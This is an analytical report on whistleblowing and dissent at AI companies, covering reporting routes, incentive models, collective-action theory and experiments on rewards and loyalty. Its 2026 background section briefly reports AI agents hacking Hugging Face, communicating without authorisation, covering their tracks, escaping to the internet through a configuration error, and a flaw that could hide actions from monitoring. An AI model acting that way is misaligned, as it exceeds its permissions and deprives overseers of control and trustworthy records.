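# Whistleblowing and dissent at AI companies: the incentives on insiders and outside critics

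## Who dissents at AI companies, and by what routes

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some of the people who build these models think their employers are taking dangerous risks or breaking promises, and some of them say so. *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.hu, lists insider warnings since June 2024, on subjects from skipped safety procedures to human extinction. Academics, journalists and campaigners who never worked at the companies make many of the same charges. An employee who speaks out can lose a job or a fortune in shares. Speaking out can also bring followers, funding and influence, and those rewards may affect what a critic says later.

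Whistleblowing means that a current or former insider discloses what they believe is wrongful conduct or a danger to someone who may be able to act on it. This definition follows *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which covers "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate" practices, not only crimes. Dissent is broader and includes any open disagreement with a company's course, from inside or outside the company, whether or not the speaker reveals a secret.

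Suppose a company finds in testing that its model can help a novice build a weapon, and leaves the result out of its safety report. An engineer who sends the result to a regulator is blowing the whistle. The engineer gives the regulator a fact that can be checked, and probably breaks a confidentiality agreement by doing so. A colleague who signs a public letter that asks the industry to slow down and contains only published information is dissenting. Signing breaks no such agreement, and the letter's influence depends only on who signed it and how many did.

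*Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a second, narrower definition of whistleblowing, under which only the release of non-public information "outside the normal channels" counts, so a report to the company's own ethics office would not qualify. The broader definition is more useful here because the same concern is often raised with a manager first and later reported in a newspaper. Companies also sometimes contest the label by describing the source of a leak as a disgruntled employee, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out.

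### The setting in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also communicated with each other without authorisation that summer and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. By then company leaders were themselves asking for a slower pace. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that even "an extra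 year or two" could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to give outside evaluators more access. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, Amodei pledged to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). By early December he had published a second essay, and OpenAI had announced that it would let some evaluators work inside the company (thezvi, *AI #197*, a blog post). An employee who calls for restraint may therefore be agreeing with the chief executive, at least in words, and the argument becomes about whether the company is doing what its leaders say.

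### Ten routes

People who object can take their concerns to different places, and their choice determines who learns what and how easily their employer can identify them.

| Route | Who learns what | How exposed the speaker is |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | One superior hears the concern, usually in full | Named, to someone with influence over pay and projects |
| Internal reporting channel | The staff who run it, often lawyers, get an account they can investigate | Anonymous if the company allows it, though details may point to the author |
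| Board | Directors get facts that executives may have kept from them | Named or anonymous; executives may find out |
| Regulator | Officials get evidence, sometimes confidential documents | Hidden from the public; the employer may guess |
| Legislator | Lawmakers get an account; at an open hearing, so does everyone | Low in a private briefing, complete at a hearing |
| Third-party evaluator | Outside testers get technical detail, within the access the company grants | The company often knows which staff deal with them |
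| Journalist | The reporter learns the facts and usually the name; readers learn the facts | Depends on the reporter's care and on how few people knew |
| Public resignation | Everyone learns that the person left and why, often without new facts | Complete, though the employer can no longer dismiss them |
| Open letter | Everyone learns that a number of staff hold a view | Shared among the signatories, some of whom may stay anonymous |
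| Protest | Press and passers-by learn of a demand | Visible in person; most serious for current staff |

Most people begin at the top of this table. According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, employees in the great majority of cases tell someone inside the organisation and don't want to bring it bad publicity. They tend to take their concerns outside when the organisation punishes or discourages them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, went straight to the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. This is Kokotajlo's account of a private conversation, and such conversations seldom leave any other record.

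Companies promise more protection to employees who use formal channels. OpenAI has had a hotline for anonymous reports since April 2024, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which presses companies to publish their reporting policies. Microsoft's safety framework offers anonymity and protection from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture" based on that passage, which is a high score for a written promise. Who runs the channel matters at least as much as what the company promises. Transformer reported in December 2025 that reports at OpenAI go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit.

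A board can overrule executives, but it depends on them for most of what it knows. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the OpenAI directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023 felt he had told them too little about his outside investments. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes an internal audit team that would give the board independent information and serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) does not settle who should receive whistleblowers' reports, but mentions both a company's board and a designated government body.

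Insiders can also take their concerns to regulators and legislators, who are outside the company and have powers of their own. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law. Five senators then wrote to Altman, but AIWI notes that nobody has disclosed whether the SEC took any action. A month later Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, made a more checkable claim in a letter to Californian lawmakers, saying that the company had deployed GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, spoke more generally when he told New York City councillors on 5 October 2026 that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms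 can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). A city council has little say over how anyone trains a model, so testimony like his is probably useful mainly because it reaches a wider audience.

Third-party evaluators, a newer kind of recipient of insiders' concerns, are outside organisations that test a company's models or safeguards, usually with access that the company grants and can withdraw. OpenAI let two of them, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face hack. In October 2026 they also reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Evaluators with this much access need to talk to employees, who can't easily tell when a helpful explanation becomes a leak.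 Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn say the company held their contact with outside evaluators against them, while OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information.

Insiders tend to go to journalists late. A journalist who reported on Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency writes in Transformer that almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with had first tried an official channel and failed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, some of whom thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic that it had delayed one model's training to improve security. Using so many sources protects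 each one but leaves readers with little to test. Portfolio.hu observed that Mills's report contained no comparable measurements of how well the companies control their models, which makes the employees' fears hard for outsiders to assess.

The remaining routes are public from the start and often disclose nothing new. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published a newspaper essay opposing its exploration of advertising in ChatGPT. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Going by the descriptions of both in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Hitzig's criticism is easier for a company to answer, because it concerns a business decision the company can defend or drop. An open letter lets people speak without resigning. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A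 Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Outsiders have done most of the protesting, but current and former employees also take part. Coxon spoke at a demonstration outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company listed its shares, and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, helped organise a demonstration against military uses of AI while still working there. After Google announced a classified Pentagon contract, she used sick leave and holiday to stop work, and she resigned in October 2026. This is her own account, relayed by HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Google rejects the premise that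 its technology is being used to harm civilians. Dissenters' aims differ, and Liguori thinks that talk of rogue models distracts from what executives are choosing to do now.

### What sets AI companies apart

Unlike an accountant who finds false invoices, many AI employees cannot point to a broken law, because the harm they fear lies in the future and no statute prohibits the work that might lead to it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of violations, but the risks that concerned the signatories of the 2024 letter "weren't illegal yet". Regulation would close only part of this gap. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, concedes that even with a list of illegal acts, novel risks may call for additional protections or rewards.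 Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, gives the example of an AI system's power to persuade people, which might not count even as a public health danger. An employee who reports such a risk has to argue about probabilities, and a manager can disagree in good faith.

Few people know the facts that matter. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives trade secrecy as its main reason for taking whistleblowing seriously in AI, since intellectual property law keeps crucial information from outsiders. The 2024 letter, quoted in Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, said of AI companies that their employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". That group may be shrinking. Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far stronger than the ones they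 sell, and that people at both companies have debated keeping future models for internal use only. If they did, outsiders could test even less for themselves. Secrecy also makes it harder for whistleblowers to stay anonymous, because an employer investigating a leak about an unreleased model has few suspects.

Dissent can also put employees' money at risk. AI companies give staff much of their pay as shares or share-like units, and for most of the industry's history the companies were private, so staff could not simply sell these on an exchange. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism even when it rests on public facts. His refusal put at risk equity he had already earned, worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and never would. A public listing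 reduces the risk somewhat, because employees who can sell some of their shares have less to fear from losing the rest, though they may still worry about the share price. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported that staff could sell 10% of theirs that day. OpenAI may list in 2027.

High pay also reflects scarcity, which helps dissenters. The most sought-after researchers have received packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, argues that this gives them enormous leverage over their employers. Staff told her that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributes the shift to what it sees in its own technology. Both explanations may be true. Only a small group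 has this kind of leverage, and contractors and junior engineers can't count on it.

Some staff took their jobs because the technology frightened them. Former OpenAI researchers who cited concerns about OpenAI's governance founded Anthropic, and safety teams there and elsewhere work on dangers that their members take seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic (research on making models pursue the goals people intend), has publicly put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, and he still works there. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two signatories of the 2024 letter, later joined Anthropic. Such views give people a reason to object, but they can also reasonably think that they do more good inside a company than outside it, which gives them a reason to stay quiet. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that employers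 fear staff will decide "they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent.

### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence fully covers dissent at AI companies. Researchers can use theory to predict which changes should make an insider more likely to speak, given assumptions about what people want and know, but not how often anyone does. Experiments can isolate the effect of a reward or a guarantee of protection, though they usually involve small sums and no risk to anyone's career. Records and surveys from finance, medicine or government cover people with real careers at stake, but the wrongdoing in those fields was more often illegal than at AI companies. Contracts, company policies and statutes show what an employer may do to a critic or has promised not to do, but not what happens in practice. Case reports from AI companies are the most direct evidence,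 but there are few of them, the parties often dispute them, and the people in them tend to be prominent researchers with unusual options.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who never appear in any record. An employee who keeps quiet can't be counted, and a concern that a manager resolves in a week produces no news story. Company statistics could fill part of the gap, but as of December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI had not committed to publishing figures on how staff used its reporting channel or what came of their reports. If nearly all of a journalist's sources tried the official channel and failed, that doesn't show how often the channel works, because he has met only people for whom it failed. Two reports hint at what goes unrecorded. Kokotajlo told Reuters that several former colleagues had come to him privately with their worries since the Hugging Face hack. AIWI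 cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's old exit agreements, which forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. The public learned how far the restrictions went only after Kokotajlo refused to sign.

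## How an insider decides whether to speak: the theory

An employee who keeps quiet may still think a danger is serious. They may expect a report to change nothing, or to cost them more than they can bear. Economists would set out this choice as a sum, with the expected gains from speaking on one side and the expected costs on the other. An insider who decided this way would speak if

pV + R > qL + K

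where

- p is the chance that speaking changes the outcome;
- V is the value the person puts on that change, expressed as a windfall they would find equally welcome;
- R is any reward they expect for speaking;
- q is the chance of retaliation;
- L is what retaliation would cost them in lost equity, pay and standing;
- K is the legal cost, such as a lawyer's fees, which they pay whether or not the employer retaliates.

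This example uses invented numbers for the engineer whose company left a dangerous test result out of its safety report. She thinks a report to a regulator has a 10% chance of getting the result published, and she values publication at $2 million, so her expected gain is $200,000. She expects no reward. She puts the chance of retaliation at 40%. Retaliation would cost her $900,000 in shares, $300,000 in pay and $200,000 in damage to her reputation, so L is $1.4 million and her expected loss is $560,000. A lawyer costs another $40,000, which brings her expected cost to $600,000. This is more than her expected gain, so she stays silent.

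Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of this sum. The effects in the table are invented too.

| Remedy | Term it changes | Assumed effect | Gain against cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | q | Chance of retaliation falls to 10% | $200,000 against $180,000 | Speaks |
| Legal protection | L (and q, if it deters the employer) | A court would restore half her shares and pay | $200,000 against $360,000 | Silent |
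| Reward | R | 25% chance of a $2 million award | $700,000 against $600,000 | Speaks |
| Legal aid | K | Someone else pays the lawyer | $200,000 against $560,000 | Silent |

Reporting anonymously may be the easiest way to lower q, but it can also lower p. A regulator may take an unsigned report less seriously and can't easily ask its author follow-up questions. If p falls from 10% to 5%, the engineer's expected gain drops to $100,000 and she again stays silent. And when only four people have seen a test result, leaving her name off the report may barely reduce q.

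Legal protection works best against losses that can be proved and valued in court. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes how the Los Angeles police used to respond to officers who reported wrongdoing by transferring them to stations far from their homes, a practice officers called "freeway therapy". One officer who sued over such treatment won $3.6 million from a jury, then accepted $2.5 million so that the city would drop its appeals. Smaller slights, such as losing a promotion to an equally qualified colleague, are much harder to prove.

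Whistleblowers can earn a reward only if someone has broken a law. Under the US securities statute that Ayres and Unkovic cite, a whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money recovered through enforcement. If the dangerous conduct is legal, as it often is at AI companies, there is no fine to share, so the reward R is zero however large the public benefit.

Legal aid barely affects the engineer's decision because her shares make up most of the total. It matters more to people with less to lose. A contractor might own no shares, stand to lose $300,000 through retaliation, and think a report has a 7% chance of working because managers take contractors less seriously. At the same V and q, the contractor's expected gain is $140,000 and the expected cost is $160,000, including $40,000 for a lawyer. Free legal help would lower the expected cost to $120,000, which is enough to change the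 decision.

### Leaving or objecting

The engineer could also resign without saying why. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives them more time to object.

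A threat to leave can make an objection more effective. Suppose a researcher asks her company to delay a release. The delay would cost $5 million, and replacing her would cost $20 million (both figures are invented). If managers think there is a 10% chance that she will resign if refused, refusing costs $2 million on average, less than the delay, so they refuse. If they think the chance is 50%, refusing costs $10 million on average, so they do better to agree. A credible threat therefore raises p in the inequality.

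Managers will believe a researcher's threat to resign if she has another offer and won't lose much by going. Shares that she would forfeit on departure therefore weaken her position, and if she is so loyal that she would never leave, she can't make the threat credibly. Managers also have to believe that she'll stay if they agree to what she asks, so she has nothing to offer them if she is leaving anyway. The threat also fails if managers would be glad to see her go, which may well be true of a persistent critic whose technical work they can replace.

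Exit can also weaken voice. The people who leave first over a decline in standards tend to be those who care most about standards and have the best alternatives. They were also the most likely to object while they were there. Their departure leaves a more compliant staff, even if nobody who remains has changed their mind. Managers then hear fewer complaints and may conclude that the problem has gone away.

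A rival with a reputation for caution therefore has two opposite effects. Anthropic gives safety researchers at OpenAI somewhere to go, which makes a threat to leave more believable but also makes it easier for them to stop arguing and leave. Hirschman's theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, and that probably depends on whether the researchers use the threat before they leave. A public resignation combines exit with voice, though only once. The person who resigns can speak more freely afterwards but no longer sees what the company is doing, so their knowledge goes out of date.

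### When several people know

So far the engineer has decided alone. But if ten colleagues have seen the same test result, each can hope that another will report it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game in which each of n people chooses whether to act. If at least one does, everyone gets a benefit b, and each person who acted loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing.

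The game has n solutions in which exactly one person speaks and the rest keep quiet, but everyone would prefer someone else to be that person, and without talking to each other they can't settle who it is. The remaining symmetrical solution has everyone choosing at random with the same probability. Call the probability that each stays silent s. People will only randomise if speaking and silence pay equally well. Speaking pays b − c for certain. Silence pays b unless all the other n − 1 people are silent too, which happens with probability s^(n−1). So

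b − c = b(1 − s^(n−1))

which gives s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n people stay silent is s^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

When the cost is half the benefit, so that c/b = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | just under 50% |

Each person is less likely to speak in a larger group, as one would expect. More surprisingly, total silence also becomes more likely, even though more people could speak. In this solution, people are indifferent between speaking and staying silent only if the chance that all the *others* stay silent equals c/b, whatever the size of the group. Total silence requires one more person to stay silent, and that person is more likely to do so in a larger group.

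If the engineer's report were certain to work, she would gain $2 million at an expected cost of $600,000, so she would speak if she were the only one who knew. But if ten people in exactly her position knew, there would be about a 26% chance that all of them stayed silent.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The models assume that one report is enough and always works, and that everyone has the same costs and benefits, knows how many others are informed, and cares only about their own payoff. They also assume that people choose once, at the same time, without talking. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) relaxes one of these conditions by taking offers anonymously and choosing one volunteer to do the job, but still finds that inaction becomes more likely as the group grows. An ethics office that asked for several potential witnesses but needed only one would face the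 same difficulty. When volunteers divide the cost equally, as in Weesie and Franzen's model, people volunteer more often, but in theory larger groups still do too little. If the cost falls steeply with each extra volunteer, larger groups can do better.

Communication changes the game more. Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only for the case where players can talk freely. Colleagues who trust each other can agree on who will report and promise to support that person. But at a company that investigates leaks, even that conversation is risky, so raising the subject first is itself a small volunteer's dilemma.

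Real groups also do better than the theory predicts. *Let George Do It* notes that large groups have often overcome this kind of free-riding, and experiments with the game also suggest that they can. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play it once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteers paid €5 or €8. With the €5 cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as predicted. In the group of about 100, 21% volunteered, compared with a prediction of less than 1%. All sixteen groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. The higher cost clearly reduced volunteering only in the groups of three.

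Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but it was also rarer for nobody to volunteer. They explain this by adding random variation to people's choices in their model. They also found that some people were consistently more willing to volunteer than others. One such person is enough, and a large group is more likely to contain one. This is encouraging for disclosure, but volunteers in these experiments gave up only a few euros from a gain they would not otherwise have had. The experiments can't show how many people would still volunteer if it put their careers at risk.

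The volunteer's dilemma best fits disclosures where one speaker may be enough. An employee who passes on a hidden test result may give a regulator everything it needs, so a second employee who sends the same result adds little. The model fits less well for an open letter that says a company's safety culture is poor, which needs many signatures because the claim rests on the signatories' judgement. Each extra signature makes the letter more believable and the next signature safer, so explaining it requires a different model.

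### Waiting for others to sign

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices whose drawbacks depend on how many others make them. His main illustration was a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also discussed strikes. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. He expected teachers without tenure, who are easier to dismiss, to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it.

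In a square of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

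The general rule is short. If r(t) is the proportion who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the proportion of people whose threshold is x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when F(r) = r, that is, when everyone willing to join at the current level has already joined.

An open letter can work in the same way. In an invented company, all 100 employees agree with a letter. Five will sign whatever anyone else does, 10 more will sign once there are 5 names, 25 more once there are 15, and the remaining 60 only once there are 50. The letter gets 5 signatures, then 15, then 40, and stops. If three of the first five had resigned in protest the previous year, the letter would get two signatures and nobody else would join. Those three resignations would reduce the total by 38, so the effect Hirschman described when critics leave can be much larger than the number of departures suggests.

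So the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many employees agree. In this example, two almost identical staffs with the same opinion produce two signatures in one case and 40 in the other. An organiser who approaches the most willing people first, and shows their names to the next group, will collect more signatures than an organiser who sends everybody the same email. A famous researcher's signature may count for more than an ordinary one, but Granovetter's simplest model gives every participant equal weight.

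Letting people sign anonymously lowers their thresholds because it reduces the chance of retaliation. But an anonymous signature may do less to persuade the next person, who can't tell whether it comes from a respected colleague. Every current OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter did so anonymously. This is consistent with current staff needing more people to join them before they take the risk publicly, though thirteen signatories are too few to test the idea.

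Thresholds explain why people wait when they can see what others are doing, but inside a company they often can't see what others think. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. When many employees do this, each sees colleagues who seem content and concludes that no one else would object. Each then stays silent, which helps convince the others that everyone is content. This can last a long time and end abruptly, because when a small event leads a few people to speak honestly, it also changes what the others believe their colleagues think. Kuran applied the argument to revolutions that had surprised almost everyone, including many of the participants.

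An open letter at an AI company can reveal concerns that staff had kept to themselves. Employees who had assumed that only the safety team was worried may find the names of engineers from other teams on it. An anonymous internal survey could reveal the same thing at less risk, if staff trusted the anonymity and management published the result. A letter can also overstate support, because once most of a team has signed, a member who disagrees may sign to avoid awkward questions. A reader who sees only the final list of names can't tell who signed out of concern and who signed under pressure.

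### Releasing reports together

Ayres and Unkovic propose a way for people to avoid being the first to speak out. In their information escrow, a person gives a report to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it confidential and passes it on only if others make matching reports. They developed the idea mainly for sexual harassment at universities and suggest extending it to whistleblowing. If the escrow requires two complaints, the intermediary holds the first complaint about a professor until a second arrives, then sends both to the authorities together. Someone filing a complaint doesn't know whether the intermediary will hold it or forward it at once, but knows that it won't go forward alone.

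The scheme addresses two reasons for waiting. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and to punish. People may also be unsure whether what they saw was wrong, and become more confident when they learn that others objected to the same thing. Ayres and Unkovic call this "wrongdoing uncertainty", and it is probably common among AI employees who fear a danger that no law forbids. An escrow can also make reports more credible, because matching details are stronger evidence when later accusers didn't know about the earlier complaint and so couldn't have copied it.

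To test whether an escrow would help, Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain first and that 20% of the others would come forward after a public complaint. With an escrow available, 5% of those who would have complained directly used it instead, as did 15% of those who would have kept quiet. The escrow raised the average chance that a harassing professor was investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. For a professor with only one victim, the chance fell slightly, from 10% to 9.5%, because some victims who would have complained openly used the escrow instead, and there was no second victim to file a matching complaint.

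In a simulation that required two matching complaints, nearly three quarters of those placed in escrow never found a match. When it required three, about 97% stayed in escrow. These figures rest on guesses that Ayres and Unkovic collected informally from professors and students, and the model leaves out false complaints, so the results show only that an escrow could help under plausible conditions. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors complain directly at any time, in effect withdrawing from the escrow. They think escrows are most useful where people report too little and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

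AI companies meet the first condition more clearly than the second. One engineer may know about a skipped test and another about a misleading sentence in the report on it, and an intermediary who looks for identical complaints would miss the connection. An intermediary can match harassment complaints by the name of the accused, but comparing safety concerns would require someone with technical knowledge to read confidential material. Employees might break their contracts by handing that material over. Delay is also more dangerous if the concern is about a model that the company will release next week. A match between colleagues who attend the same meetings also proves less than a match between strangers, because the colleagues' accounts are less independent.

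The idea is easier to use for open letters, because the organiser needs only each employee's name and the number of other signatures they require. Each employee promises to sign if at least that many others do, and the organiser publishes nothing until enough promises can be met together. In the invented company, the 60 cautious employees each want 50 names. If all 100 employees make their promises, every condition is met and the letter can appear with 100 signatures instead of 40. It would still have 97 if the three early signatories had left. The same method would work for Granovetter's second crowd, in which everyone is willing to act alongside the other 99 but nobody is willing to go second.

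Conditional promises work because signing can stall at more than one number of signatories. People who sign one at a time get stuck at the lowest number, but promising conditionally lets them move directly to a higher one. They have to trust the organiser, however, with a list that their employer would like to see. Ayres and Unkovic also suggest a version for the press, in which an intermediary sends reports to a newspaper only when there are several, so that each source knows the journalist has others. They warn that the intermediary might be open to a defamation claim.

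### Duty, identity and doubt

All of these models assume that people speak when they expect to gain more than they lose, counting more than money. But some people say they had to speak because it was right. Someone who feels a duty to report a danger may do it even when p is close to zero, and may be offended by the suggestion that a larger R would have helped. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Adding a large enough term for the satisfaction of having done one's duty would make the inequality fit his choice. But if his refusal is the only evidence for the size of that term, the inequality could be made to fit any decision, so it doesn't explain the one he made.

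Hirschman later came to think he had been wrong to treat voice only as a burden. Trying to change something can itself be rewarding, so people may object even when they expect to lose. This helps explain why some people speak up rather than free-ride, since someone who values taking part gains nothing by leaving it to a colleague.

Identity is also hard to fit into the inequality, which takes V as given, because people's jobs and friends affect what they value. Suppose two employees know about the same hidden test result and have the same money at stake. One who thinks of herself mainly as a safety researcher may see silence as a betrayal of her profession, while one who thinks of herself mainly as a member of the company may see disclosure as the betrayal. Loyalty may also change gradually, which a calculation made on one day doesn't capture. An employee who would have spoken in her first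 year may no longer consider it in her fifth.

Doubt about the danger is easier to include in the calculation, at least on paper. If the engineer thinks there is only a 60% chance that the omitted result describes a real danger, and a false alarm is worth nothing to her, her expected gain falls from $200,000 to $120,000. It falls further if she thinks a false alarm would hurt colleagues or make people ignore the next warning. This gives her a good reason to wait for other opinions. But if everyone waits for the same reason, nobody learns anything from the silence. Ten employees who have all read the same alarming memo may also mistake their agreement for ten separate pieces of evidence.

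The inequality works least well when the possible harm is enormous. By this logic, an employee who believes that AI could kill everyone, and who sets V correspondingly high, should accept almost any personal loss even when p is very small. Yet some people with such beliefs work at AI companies and do not denounce their employers. One explanation is that they don't calculate this way. Another is that the inequality compares speaking with doing nothing, when the real alternative is to keep working on safety from inside.

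Suppose the engineer's report has a 10% chance of success, but she thinks that quiet work inside the company has an 8% chance of achieving the same result and that reporting would end that work. Reporting then improves the odds by only two percentage points, and her expected gain from it falls from $200,000 to $40,000. Her judgement may be sound, but it is also convenient for somebody with $900,000 in shares, and neither she nor an outside observer can reliably check the 8%.

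## What experiments show about rewards, protection and loyalty

The decision inequality lists what might sway an insider, but not how strongly each factor does. That is hard to measure from real companies' records, which contain only the wrongdoing that came to light and the reports that people made. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) gives the example of a new law that protects whistleblowers, after which the number of reports stays the same. The law may have failed, or it may have made people so willing to report that employers now behave better. In a laboratory, researchers can observe every offence and every decision to keep quiet.

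### Fairness against loyalty

Reporting a colleague may be fair to the people harmed and still feel like a betrayal. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies of this conflict, run on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 83 people answered questions about whether they valued fairness or loyalty more. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report offences ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who leaned towards fairness were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). Average willingness fell from 5.3 when the offender was a stranger to 4.3 when the offender was a close relative.

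The next two studies tried to change what people valued. Participants wrote short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, and then rated the same offences. Among 142 people, the average rating was 4.98 for those who had argued for justice and 4.47 for those who had argued for loyalty, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. Because some of them may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, Waytz and colleagues told another 151 people that the essay and the ratings belonged to separate studies, and the gap narrowed to 0.36. In both studies, the essays clearly affected how people would treat friends and relatives but barely affected how they would treat strangers.

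In a fourth study, 135 people recalled a time when they had reported someone they knew, or had chosen not to. Readers who coded the answers found that 72% of those who had reported gave fairness as a reason, compared with 5% of those who had not. People can make their reasons sound better afterwards, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

The last study recorded an action. After writing about fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, 157 people saw sloppy work supposedly done by the previous participant. They then said whether that person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. The fairness group averaged 4.36 out of 7 and the loyalty group 3.72, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. Participants lost nothing by recommending a block, and the target was a stranger. None of the essay studies had a group write about a neutral topic, so the fairness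 essays may have encouraged reporting, the loyalty essays may have discouraged it, or both.

Loyalty can favour reporting as well as silence. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers also choose between loyalties, and that the choice depends on how abstractly they see the situation. Reminding staff of the wider groups they belong to may therefore make reporting easier. Managers could use the same idea to discourage reports, by asking staff to be loyal to a mission that supposedly depends on the company's success.

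### Paying people to report

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) grouped students at the University of California, Santa Barbara into small firms. Of the 471 participants, 206 played employees. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first did sums and identified paintings for shared earnings, to build some loyalty between them. The manager could then double the firm's fund by breaking the law, at the expense of six students who played the public. The employees would gain from the crime because they received part of the fund. Each employee said in advance whether they would report it.

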